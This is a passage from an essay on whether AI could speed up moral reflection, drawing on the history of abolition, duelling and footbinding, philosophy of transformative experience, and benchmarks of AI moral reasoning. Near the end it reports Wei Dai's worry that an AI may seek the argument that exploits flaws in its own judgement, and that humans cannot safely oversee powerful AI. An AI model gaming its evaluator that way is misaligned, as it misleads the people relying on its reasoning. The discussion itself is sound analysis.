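In Brown's account, the American Revolution made disapproval of slavery politically useful. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters for slavery, so opposing slavery became a way for each side to show its virtue. Several groups then found that the cause served their other aims. Quakers could use it to strengthen their identity, and Evangelicals to make piety fashionable. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important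 figure in England, was about 24 and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think these motives made anyone insincere, but they do mean that a sound argument wasn't enough to get these people started.

Even then, the movement had to wait for Parliament. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, but the slave trade continued until a new ministry came to power in 1806 after the death of the prime minister, William Pitt. The ministry lasted about a year, and abolition was one of the few things its members could agree to do. Emancipation followed the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the franchise and brought in MPs less friendly to the planters. Neither the change of ministry nor the Reform Act came about because of slavery. Waiting for these political changes counts as part of W, the world-paced work in the earlier formula for the total time of a reflection.

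Some of the delay did involve ideas. Brown says he now gives intellectual change more weight than he did in his book. One traditional defence of slavery was that slaves were prisoners from a just war whose captors had spared their lives, but by the mid-eighteenth century critics were treating this as a convenient fiction. People had also begun to regard strong feeling as a sign of good character. Abolitionists appealed to this attitude by circulating a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Fast reasoners could have refuted the just-war defence much earlier, but it is less clear that they could have made readers care about the diagram.

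MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way. Wyman-McCarthy notes that MacAskill stresses the choices activists made, while Brown stresses the unusual moment after the American war, when those choices could have an effect. Brown told Wiblin that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely, but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that they weren't inevitable. He is clearer that the unlikely step was the start of a movement, and that once Britain had one, some kind of law against the trade or slavery became much more probable.

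Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* complains that MacAskill's account of abolition includes moral campaigners but omits revolution, war and the payments to slaveowners. The complaint is fair with regard to the timing of abolition as well as its causes. In Haiti, enslaved people won their freedom through a revolution that began in 1791. Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, notes that revolts in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 strengthened the abolitionists in Britain and added to the pressure for emancipation.

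If Brown and MacAskill are right that the change was contingent, we can't infer much from the 145 years about how long such a change normally takes. Without the quarrel with America, the same arguments might have taken another century to succeed.

### Duels and bound feet

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah looked for a common pattern in how the slave trade, duelling in Britain and footbinding in China ended. According to Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, he found that people widely agreed these practices were wrong long before effective movements arose against them. He thinks each ended when it came to seem dishonourable.

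In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea, who had accused him of dishonesty. Duelling was illegal, the churches condemned it, and Francis Bacon, as attorney general, had attacked it in 1614. Wellington fought anyway to defend his honour as a gentleman.

Appiah attributes the decline of duelling partly to class. Merchants, lawyers and other self-made men had taken it up, so it no longer marked anyone as an aristocrat, and newspapers made the participants look ridiculous. In 1844 the army changed its rules to say that an honourable man could apologise or accept an apology. The last fatal duel in England was in 1852. Davis, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, agrees that changes in social class were necessary, but he doesn't see why that makes the moral arguments irrelevant. They may have gained force once the class that ignored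 them had lost its authority. That seems a better reading, since ridicule works best on people who already half suspect they are doing something foolish.

Footbinding is a harder test because each family had much more at stake. Mothers bound their young daughters' feet to stop them growing, aiming for an adult foot about three inches long. The Chinese scholar Che Ruoshui objected in the thirteenth century that small girls who had done nothing wrong were suffering without limit. The Qing dynasty tried to ban the practice in the seventeenth century and failed. But in one conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% of those born around 1889 to 94% of those born a decade later and none of those born in 1919.

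Appiah attributes the end of footbinding largely to national honour. China had lost a war to Japan in 1895, and in 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing made the country look so ridiculous to foreigners as footbinding. Davis points out that Kang also argued that women with bound feet had weak children, which would hold China back in competition with other nations. So at least one of the persuasive arguments was new, though it was biologically wrong.

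The reformers also solved a practical problem. A family that was alone in giving up foot-binding could make its daughter unmarriageable, even if every other family secretly wanted to stop. *How does repugnance change over time?* (2010), a blog post that quotes Appiah's account, credits the campaign with creating organisations whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women whose feet were bound. Once enough families in a district had joined, a girl with natural feet had plenty of possible husbands. This helps explain how the custom could last for centuries and then vanish within a generation.

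The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer a very different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), based on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women from Chinese villages, many of whom had bound feet. They argue that binding kept young girls sitting still to spin, weave and do other handwork that their families could sell. When factories made this work nearly worthless, families had less reason to bind. On this view, the reformers' pledges spread when they did because cheap factory yarn had already reduced the income a family gave up by keeping one.

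The timing alone can't settle the matter, since the ports and railways that brought in factory goods probably also brought in missionaries and reformist newspapers. The labour explanation works better for poor villages than for rich families, whose daughters didn't need to earn money. Another anthropologist, John Shepherd, compared rates of binding in Taiwan and northern China and argued in 2018 that competition for status explains them better than girls' work does. Quite possibly, status started the custom among the rich, labour helped sustain it among the poor, and both reasons weakened at about the same time. Almost none of this depended on people discovering that foot-binding hurt girls.

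### Security and the reach of moral concern

Other scholars look for general conditions that make moral change possible. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up with enough food and little fear of violence care more about freedom and self-expression, and less about order and conformity. He thought people mostly form their priorities before adulthood. If so, values lag behind prosperity by decades, because much of the change has to come from younger generations replacing older ones.

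Inglehart's best-known test asks people to choose their country's two most important goals from a list of four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He called those who chose the first two "materialists" and those who chose the last two "postmaterialists". In six West European countries, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one around 1970. By 2006, postmaterialists were slightly more numerous, according to data from the World Values Survey, which Inglehart founded.

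The large fall in inflation after the 1970s seriously weakens this measure, because fewer people would have chosen fighting rising prices even if their values hadn't changed. Harold Clarke and colleagues showed in 1999 that replacing prices with unemployment in the list changed the results considerably. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods found in 2016 that the survey's broader value scales don't reliably measure the same thing in different countries, so comparisons between rich and poor countries are doubtful.

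Brown completely rejected Wiblin's suggestion that rising wealth and education might have ended slavery anyway. He said that the wealthiest nations in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and that later imperial powers used their wealth to dominate others. These examples count more against a theory about national wealth than against Inglehart's, which concerns the security of ordinary people. But most people in Britain were still poor in 1787, so Inglehart's theory doesn't explain abolition very well either.

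The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a related account in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They think evolution left humans with a flexible moral psychology. Where disease, violence and competition between groups are common, people tend to develop a morality that favours their own group. Where life is safer and institutions let strangers benefit from cooperating, people can extend concern to outsiders, and eventually to animals. This depends partly on how threatened people feel, so a politician who persuades them that foreigners carry disease can reverse the process even in a fairly safe society.

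If AI made nearly everyone secure during a period of very fast technological change, people might become more willing to accept demanding moral conclusions. But they might become less willing, just as those conclusions arrived, if AI took their jobs and made them afraid of rival countries. Forethought adds that liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case the trend may not continue once human labour loses its economic value.

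Nigel Pleasants, another philosopher, argues that slavery lasted so long mainly because people saw it as indispensable, and that they could act on its wrongness only once the practical barriers to imagining an alternative were gone. By the early nineteenth century, wage labour was an obvious alternative. Abolitionists claimed that it would also be more productive on the plantations. Slaveholders denied this, and Brown thinks they turned out to be largely right. So an alternative may only need to look workable for the moral argument to take effect.

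### What a class on eating meat changes

Argument may still affect behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this by teaching university students about the ethics of eating meat and then checking what they bought.

*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes a first experiment in which students in four large philosophy classes studied the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The meat group read a ten-page article arguing against buying factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a short video. Campus receipts were available for 495 students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 28% to 25% in the meat group and didn't change in the other group.

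*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports the follow-up, which included 730 students in three classes. The share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% before the lesson to 54% a few days after it. The researchers could match food purchases to only 113 students. Among these, meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases, while it stayed at about 30% in a comparison group of 226 students who hadn't had the lesson. Meat purchases fell by about the same amount whether or not the students' teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

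Half of the discussion groups had watched a video with footage from factory farms, which made no detectable difference to students' opinions. Meat purchases fell to 21% among students who saw the video and 25% among those who didn't, though the drop in the latter group was only just statistically significant. So reading and discussion probably changed what some students ate, even without the video.

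The lesson changed students' opinions more than their lunch purchases. Afterward, 20% of purchases by students who called factory-farmed meat unethical still contained it, compared with 26% for everyone else. Brown describes a similar gap between belief and behavior among people who hated the slave trade but kept buying sugar. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust had earlier found that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors on measures from charitable giving to returning library books, so more years of moral thinking don't seem to close the gap.

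It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. The pandemic ended the 2023 study's data collection after a few months. Andrew Jalil and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 215 economics students in ten classes. Half of the classes heard about meat's effects on the climate and on health, and the other half heard about economic inequality. In the first group, the share of purchases containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then seemed to return to its old level within the year. It stayed roughly constant in the second group. But a longer follow-up by the same team, published in 2023, found a reduction lasting three years.

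At the end of the lesson, the students in the 2023 study could also pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. 39% did, but the share ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. All the groups had read the same article, so the difference looks like a small version of what the anti-footbinding societies achieved, with people readier to act on an argument when they can see others doing it.

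### How long the arguments waited

The dates below show roughly how much time passed between a clear argument against each practice and the end of that practice. The campaign date for footbinding is when a missionary in Xiamen founded a society against it.

| Practice | Clear early argument | Organised campaign | End | Total gap | What mostly filled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in Britain's colonies | 1688 | 1787 | 1833 | 145 years | No movement, then planters' interests and an unreformed Parliament |
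| Duelling in England | 1614 | Early 1840s | 1852 | About 240 years | Gentlemen's need to defend their standing |
| Footbinding in China | About 1270 | 1874 | About 1919 | About 650 years | Marriage prospects, status and perhaps girls' labour |

The starting dates are debatable. Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, condemned the ownership of human beings in about 380, which would make the gap for slavery more than 1,400 years. The list also includes only practices that have ended. Factory farming continues half a century after Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), so the length of its gap is still unknown.

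In all three cases, most of the time passed before anyone organised a campaign. Some of it went into improving the arguments, but probably not much. Suppose abolition needed 25 years of purely intellectual work after 1688, and AI could have done it overnight. If everything else had taken as long as it did, slavery would have ended in 1808 instead of 1833. That would have spared hundreds of thousands of people a great deal of suffering, but shortened the process by only 17%.

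The rest of the time a moral revolution takes can shrink too, if interests, institutions and status change faster. Factory yarn may have reduced footbinding more in 20 years than moral criticism had in 600. Cheap meat grown from cells could similarly reduce cruelty to chickens, and AI might help to invent it. Societies could also organise pledges or hold votes more quickly. But these methods work just as well for bad changes, since a government can make cruelty profitable and honour people for it.

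### Finding a conclusion and getting people to adopt it

A fast reflection may not need a whole society to change its behaviour. Ending footbinding required millions of families to give up the practice, but avoiding a galaxy filled with barely happy minds might only require persuading the few governments or companies able to send ships there. If the reflection is meant to advise them before they do something irreversible, discovering the right conclusion could be most of the task, and AI should speed up that part most.

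Even so, discovering a conclusion includes recognising that it is right. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, spent decades denouncing it with stunts that exasperated his fellow Quakers. In one sense he had finished the moral reflection on slavery by the 1730s. But most people who knew him thought he was a crank, and there were plenty of real cranks with equally strong convictions. A reflection that produced Lay's conclusion alongside a thousand others would still need a way to tell which one to trust.

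The few decision-makers would also have interests of their own, and persuading a small group is quicker than persuading a nation only if the group doesn't profit from the mistake. By the 1790s most of the British public seemed to oppose the slave trade, and in 1792 the House of Commons voted to end it gradually, but the House of Lords blocked the measure.

Vested interests can grow over time, which gives people a good reason to reach moral conclusions early. The slave trade grew enormously in the middle of the eighteenth century, so the planters who fought abolition in the 1790s had far more to lose than planters did in 1688. Nobody yet has a financial stake in settling other galaxies. If some way of using them would be terrible, fast reflection could reveal this before anyone had invested in it.

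## What experience teaches that argument does not

Fast reflection can help people avoid a terrible use of the galaxies only if reasoners can recognise a terrible life before anyone has lived it. The third premise assumes they can, since it allows reflection to proceed without lived experience or the succession of generations.

Suppose people could alter a mind so that it never felt grief or anger and often felt an emotion that humans don't have. Somebody may one day propose filling star systems with such minds. AIs could write a million pages in an afternoon on whether such a life is good, but several philosophers have given reasons to think the AIs would still miss something.

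### Trying a life out

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called for "different experiments of living". He thought people should be free to try unusual ways of living at their own risk, and so show in practice what those ways are worth. He argued that variety in conduct is useful for the same reason as variety in opinion, which is that humans are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths.

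The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) developed this into an account of how people can test ideas about what is good. Her main case is Mill's own life. His father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that only pleasure is good in itself and that pleasures differ only in amount. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, realised that he wouldn't, and fell into a long depression. Reading Wordsworth helped him out of it, and he came to think that some pleasures are of a higher kind than others.

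Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, remarks on how first-personal this kind of experiment is. Mill was the only subject, and a follower of Bentham could reply that Mill had simply been overworked. Still, trying to live by Bentham's doctrine showed Mill what was wrong with it, which years of argument in his father's house had not done.

Anderson has since applied the idea to the rules of a society. In the Prindle Institute's podcast interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she uses the term "simulated deliberation" for philosophers' habit of imagining a case and consulting their own reactions. People often regret real decisions they made carefully and with all the information, so she expects deliberation about imaginary decisions to be even less reliable. Her example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's famous defence of abortion, which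 imagines that people grow from seeds that drift through windows and take root in carpets. Anderson says that a society where this happened would differ so much from ours that we have no idea which rules would suit it. We could be equally unable to tell which rules would suit a society without grief.

Volunteers could try the altered emotions for 20 years and discover effects that are hard to predict. Perhaps a mother who can't grieve takes less care of her living children, or friendships wither because nobody gets angry enough to say what is wrong. But Mill learned that Bentham's doctrine had failed him when he became miserable, and the alteration might stop the volunteers from feeling such misery. Researchers therefore couldn't rely on the volunteers' satisfaction alone and would also have to look at how their children and unaltered friends were doing.

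The commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* wanted people to check moral reasoning against the world, and concluded that humanity should reflect while it expands into space, without delaying the expansion much. Mill's argument doesn't extend to this case. He defended experiments that people make at their own risk, but the settlers of a galaxy would be experimenting on all their descendants.

### Objections from the people who bear the cost

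Who interprets the results also matters. Anderson discusses the French philosopher Condorcet, who argued in 1781 that slavery violated the rights of the enslaved, yet proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most of them in slavery for decades. He feared that freeing everyone at once would ruin the economy and the slaveholders. But he wanted equal rights for women immediately, and Anderson sees racial bias in the difference. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the people in power also stood to lose different things from the two reforms, but Condorcet seems to have given little weight to how the delay would harm the enslaved.

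Anderson thinks powerful people rarely correct such a bias by arguing among themselves. They correct it when the people they wrong complain about the rules, demand changes and disrupt ordinary life until others can't ignore them. She calls this contention and compares it to blinding in drug trials, which makes a result more trustworthy without guaranteeing it is true.

Contention supplies evidence, among other things. American slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south in large numbers to become slaves. Both facts contradicted the volumes slaveholders wrote claiming that slaves were better off than Northern wage workers. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, finds something similar after emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where freed people disputed the terms of their new work and won more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles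 would have given them.

AIs could take account of evidence like this if someone recorded it. But contention also puts pressure on people, which faster thinking doesn't replace. That pressure doesn't always favour the better side, since slaveholders were willing to fight a war. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a moral change by how it came about, particularly whether people learned something or reduced a bias. This sensibly avoids assuming the answer in advance, but someone still has to judge which side is biased.

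Contention would be a poor way to learn whether the altered minds had good lives. If employers preferred workers who never got angry, unaltered people might feel forced to have the treatment, and they could strike against it. The altered workers would probably not join them. That might mean they had good lives, or that the treatment had removed the anger that makes people strike.

### Choosing a life nobody has lived

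In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Paul says that a would-be parent has no values to use in this calculation.

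Paul compares the parent to the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary learns what red looks like only when she leaves, and she can't tell beforehand whether it will delight or terrify her. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by changing what she cares about most. Tasting Vegemite is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a child is usually both.

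Cautious decision rules don't solve the problem. Under the maximin rule, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires knowing how bad each worst outcome would be. Mary can't apply the rule just by listing "red is frightening" as a possibility if she has no idea how frightening it would be.

Asking people who have already changed also has problems. In a 2014 talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that all your friends have become vampires. They say it is fabulous and that you can't understand why until you join them. She also describes a woman who is happy without children and learns that people like her nearly always love being parents. If the woman follows this evidence, she gives up her current preferences for those of somebody she may not want to become. The psychologist Molly Crockett added in the discussion that people come to prefer what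 they have chosen. The altered minds might praise their new emotions only because they chose them.

Other philosophers think Paul overstates the obstacle. Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, replies that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. This helps with the loss of grief and anger, because most people have had calm months in which they felt little of either, but it helps much less with the new emotion. *Expecting the Unexpected* grants that Paul's later work challenges decision theory, but traces the challenge to problems that decision theorists already knew about.

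Paul also sets moral considerations aside and asks only what a choice will be like for the person making it. Someone deciding on behalf of others may not need to know what their lives feel like. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know that she ought to treat the pain because thousands of patients have described it, but nobody has yet described the new emotion.

### Learning to see

Iris Murdoch and John McDowell thought moral knowledge lies largely in what a person notices. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Murdoch describes a mother-in-law who thinks her son's wife common and childish. She suspects that she is being snobbish and jealous, makes an effort to look again, and comes to see the young woman as fresh and spontaneous. McDowell argued in 1979 that nobody could write down the rules a kind person follows. At a dinner, such a person notices that no one has spoken to one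 of the guests and sees this as a reason to go over, because upbringing and practice have taught her to notice such things.

A woman whose brother has had his emotions altered might think him cold when he doesn't cry at their father's funeral. After two years in his company, she may realise that he is the one who remembers what their mother needs, or that he never mentions their father and has lost him more completely than she has. A list of facts about him might include either point among thousands of others, but she would have to know him well to see which one mattered.

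Practice can also train people to see badly. A plantation overseer with 30 years' experience saw laziness where he should have seen exhaustion, and more years in the job wouldn't have helped. Murdoch's example is also more compatible with fast reflection than it first appears. Murdoch supposes that the young woman may have emigrated or died, so the mother-in-law learns nothing new about her and only pays better attention to what she remembers. An emulation with a lifetime of memories could do that at any speed, though an AI that had never known anybody would have less to re-examine.

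### Running the trial on a computer

If moral knowledge requires lived experience, simulated people might be able to provide that experience. Running at a thousand times human speed, they would live through 50 years with altered emotions in 18 days. The trial would then no longer be one of the steps that must run in real time and that limit how quickly the whole process can finish.

How much suffering the trial causes depends on whether the simulated people are conscious. Suppose they are, and researchers try 100 versions of the alteration on 1,000 people each for 50 simulated years. If ten versions make people miserable, the trial would cause half a million years of misery. If the researchers noticed and stopped those ten after one simulated year, which would take about nine hours of real time, the total would fall to 10,000 years. Some harms would only appear later, though, such as harms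 to people who grow old without ever having mourned anyone. If the simulated people aren't conscious, they can't suffer or feel the new emotion, but the simulation might still predict how a society without anger settles its disputes.

Even a successful trial wouldn't give ordinary people the experience. Paul suspects that a perfect duplicate of you who had a child couldn't tell you enough for you to know what it is like. People would have to trust the duplicates' verdict. To collect it, researchers could start half the simulated people with ordinary emotions and half with altered ones, switch everybody after ten years, and ask both groups before and after the switch which emotions they would keep. If people always preferred the ones they had at the time, the trial would have shown only that people get attached to what they are. If nearly everyone who had tried both chose the altered emotions,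 including those who currently had ordinary ones, that would be real evidence in favor of the altered emotions. The evidence would be weaker if people who had returned to ordinary emotions could no longer properly remember the altered ones, which was Sobel's doubt about holding two very different lives in one mind.

Contention is harder to simulate than experience. Slaves could escape to the North because their owners didn't control it, and each escape cost the owners money. The organisers of a simulation would control every place its inhabitants could run to, and could replace any who refused to take part. Complaints would have force only if the organisers bound themselves beforehand, perhaps by letting the inhabitants halt the project and letting outsiders read the inhabitants' writing.

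### Learning from the human record

Mill praised experiments but thought it absurd to live as though nobody had learned anything before. AIs can draw on far more of the human record than any person could read. Bentham's Bulldog relies on this in *Can AI do philosophy?* when he considers whether an AI without feelings might miss the value of pleasure or the badness of pain. He expects AIs to learn many human intuitions from their training data, and notes that current models already describe intense, pointless pain as bad.

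This reply is a good one for grief, poverty or slavery, which people have lived through and described. Mill also gave reasons for caution that apply to AIs. Other people's experience may be too narrow, they may have misinterpreted it, or it may not suit someone unlike them. The written record of slavery, for example, includes many books by slaveholders but nothing by most of the people they enslaved.

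There is only fragmentary evidence about altered emotions. A woman known to researchers as S.M. lost both amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain, to a rare disease. She feels hardly any fear and has repeatedly ended up in danger. Her case suggests that people underrate what an unpleasant emotion does for them. There is no comparable evidence about emotions that don't exist yet.

McDowell's claim that no rulebook captures kindness is less of a problem for language models than for older computer programs, because the models learn from examples. But those examples contain only what writers have already noticed, so the woman's discovery about her brother could enter the training data only after she had made it. A Prindle Institute article on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models warns against assuming that an AI is virtuous because it often produces the right kind of moral answer.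 A person can use good advice whether or not the adviser is virtuous, but the worry becomes practical when a situation is new and nobody has yet written the right kind of answer for it.

### Whether insight needs consciousness

If an AI must be conscious to understand some moral questions, Bentham's Bulldog suggests building conscious AIs to answer them. He adds that even people who think consciousness depends on what a mind is made of usually accept that the right kind of digital mind could be conscious.

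The builders would struggle to tell whether they had succeeded. According to *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on animal and AI minds, we don't know which entities are conscious or how to test for it. An AI trained on human writing would probably describe grief convincingly whether or not it was conscious.

Consciousness wouldn't be enough, either. Mary was conscious all along and still didn't know what red looked like. A conscious AI that had never lost anyone similarly wouldn't know what grief feels like, so its builders would have to give it losses to grieve over. That would mean simulating lives, with the drawbacks already discussed.

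An AI without feelings might still be able to predict how people would respond to a new emotion. Paul concedes that Mary, with a finished science of the brain, could arguably predict which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause in her. Paul sets this aside because ordinary people have no such science, but a very advanced AI might. It could then predict whether people altered to have the new emotion would cling to it or beg to be rid of it. There would still be a moral question about whether to believe those who cling to it, and people with feelings disagree about that too.

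### Those who cannot speak for themselves

The case for slow reflection is weakest when the wronged will never be able to object, however long reflection takes. Hens, for example, will never organise a boycott. A hen about to lay will push through a heavily weighted door to reach a nest, which shows what she wants in roughly the same way as a slave's escape does. But people have to set up that test and care about the result. No human can try out a hen's life, and the laws that protect animals exist because people argued for them. This counts against any strong version of Anderson's claim, because moral concern has sometimes grown without contention by those who needed it.

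Future people can't object either until others have made the decision. If people reflected for 10,000 years, they would hear from everyone born during that time, which is a modest advantage, but most of those affected would still be born later.

Digital minds might speak, but their developers could train them to say they are content, or build them without anger. If we wait for them to protest, billions may already exist under rules that suit their owners. One contributor to a discussion of *The stakes of AI moral status* doubts that philosophy at its usual human pace will make much progress on the question before people need answers, and expects various groups to convince themselves that they have solved it anyway. Fast reflection could at least begin before billions of digital minds exist. If the AIs doing the reflecting were conscious, they would also be the first digital minds able to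 speak from experience, but they would have a stake in the answer, and their training would have influenced what they said about themselves.

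## How AI moral reasoning could be checked

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presents 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model wrote, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A mathematician can rely on one of the formal proofs after checking that the theorem's statement expresses the intended claim and running the checker, without having to trust the model or follow its reasoning.

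The checker would have helped much less if the manuscripts had been about ethics. A philosopher could translate the three claims about adding barely happy people into Lean and have a computer confirm that they contradict one another, but the computer couldn't determine which claim is false. A machine can check whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises, but somebody has to judge the premises, and there are no established answers to check those judgments against. The fourth premise of the case for fast reflection is that someone can judge them well enough.

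### Wei Dai on metaphilosophy

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai argues that we understand fairly well what people are doing when they do mathematics or science, but not when they do philosophy. He describes philosophy as a very slow, general method that seems to work on questions no established method can answer, although nobody can write down how it works.

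In mathematics, a proof ends a dispute, perhaps after a round or two of finding and repairing gaps. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical dispute. He compares philosophy to a kind of machine, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise what it has already printed. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops making revisions and its final answer is right, but an observer can't tell from the printout whether the current answer is final. Similarly, an AI that endorses the critical-level view may have finished its inquiry, or it may abandon the view after the next objection.

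Developers could try to train an AI to imitate good philosophers, but Dai thinks it would learn only part of what they do. Philosophers judge arguments, and their written judgements give an AI plenty to learn from. They also think up new arguments, but good new ones are rare, so an AI would have few examples. Each argument they encounter also changes them a little, which affects how they do everything else. Parfit's books, for example, don't record how 30 years of work changed his sense of which ideas were worth trying. An AI that had learned only to judge arguments could still search for the one it would rate highest, but that might just be the one that best exploits a flaw in its judgement. Dai sees no reason to be confident that this search would end well, especially over a long period.

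The same ignorance makes the skill hard to train, because developers can't reward progress in ethics the way they can reward working code. In 2026, Forethought asked Dai whether AIs' wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

Dai also doubts that people could make up for the lag by supervising the AIs. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* he says that humans can't safely oversee powerful AI, because they are bad at philosophy and mostly don't realise it. His examples of plausible arguments that led people astray include Ayn Rand's Objectivism and Marxist dialectical materialism. Both attracted intelligent followers who believed they had reached their views by reasoning.

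### Knowing things nobody can verify

Ord is sympathetic to Dai's position but replied that he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. We can say that people are bad at multiplying large numbers because we know the right answers and how often people miss them, whereas we know neither for philosophy. This weakens Dai's claim about humans, but it doesn't help anyone certify an AI, since it is just as unclear what being good at philosophy would mean.

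The philosopher Timothy Williamson considers philosophy a science, though not a natural one, and thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, an AI that learns to reason well in mathematics and physics may reason well about ethics too. But machines could check mathematics only after logicians had worked out precisely what a proof is, and classifying ethics as a science doesn't provide a similarly precise standard for moral arguments.

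In his essay on whether AI can do philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know many things they can't verify. For example, they know that stars still exist after moving too far away to observe, and that the universe is billions of years old and didn't begin five minutes ago with misleading fossils in place. Evolution didn't select for getting such questions right, but it produced a general ability to reason, and the philosophical knowledge came with it. Developers who aim for clear thinking about hard questions ought to do better than evolution did.

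The argument works well for the stars, about which nearly everyone agrees, but it is weaker for the disputed questions that people would put to an AI. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a probability puzzle that still divides experts, many of whom feel just as sure of the opposite answer. He adds that if moral truth is only a matter of what people would value under ideal conditions, AIs should find it easier to discover, because predictions about what people would value can be verified. Predictions about next week can be, but it is hard to see how anyone would verify a prediction about what people would value after 10,000 years of thought.

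Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but he gives no date. Even if such AIs don't get the right answers, he thinks they will probably come closer than humans do. The 60% is a personal judgement about whether such AIs could exist. The fourth premise also requires someone to recognise one. If a government had ten candidate AIs and one had the right theory of population ethics, the government would still need a way to identify it.

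### What current tests measure

Bentham's Bulldog places today's models somewhere below philosophy PhD students and above most undergraduates. Several groups have tried to measure this more systematically.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study measured perceived expertise, as its title says, so the ratings don't show which advice was morally better.

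*MoReBench* (2025) instead relies on 53 experts trained in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, who wrote marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A language model then checks which criteria a response meets.

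The test mainly scored the reasoning that models produce before they answer. Across 14 models, this reasoning met an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. (These averages are calculated from the results for individual models, and the paper's own discussion gives somewhat lower ones.) Models' scores had almost no correlation with their scores on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

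Dai would expect this lack of correlation if philosophical skill doesn't come automatically with the more measurable skills. But the test may also partly reward models for writing out more of their reasoning, which could explain the result too. In several model families, the smallest model scored best, apparently because small models write out more and so mention more of the points on the list.

The creators also checked whether the criteria favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote a high-quality argument for one conclusion and another group wrote one for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, too small a difference to be meaningful. This neutrality is good in a test of how well a model reasons, but it means the test can't show whether a conclusion is true. A model that defends a seriously wrong action can score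 as well as one that condemns it.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores reflect the test more than the models. They asked models to write the marking criteria for a dilemma, as the philosophers had done. The criteria from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed, while the same models' ordinary answers to the dilemmas scored only 68 to 72. The philosophers also missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of theirs, although many of the points the philosophers missed were about how to present an analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion.

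Zhu and Lazar then found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's rule that a criterion should fit most good answers instead of one particular line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

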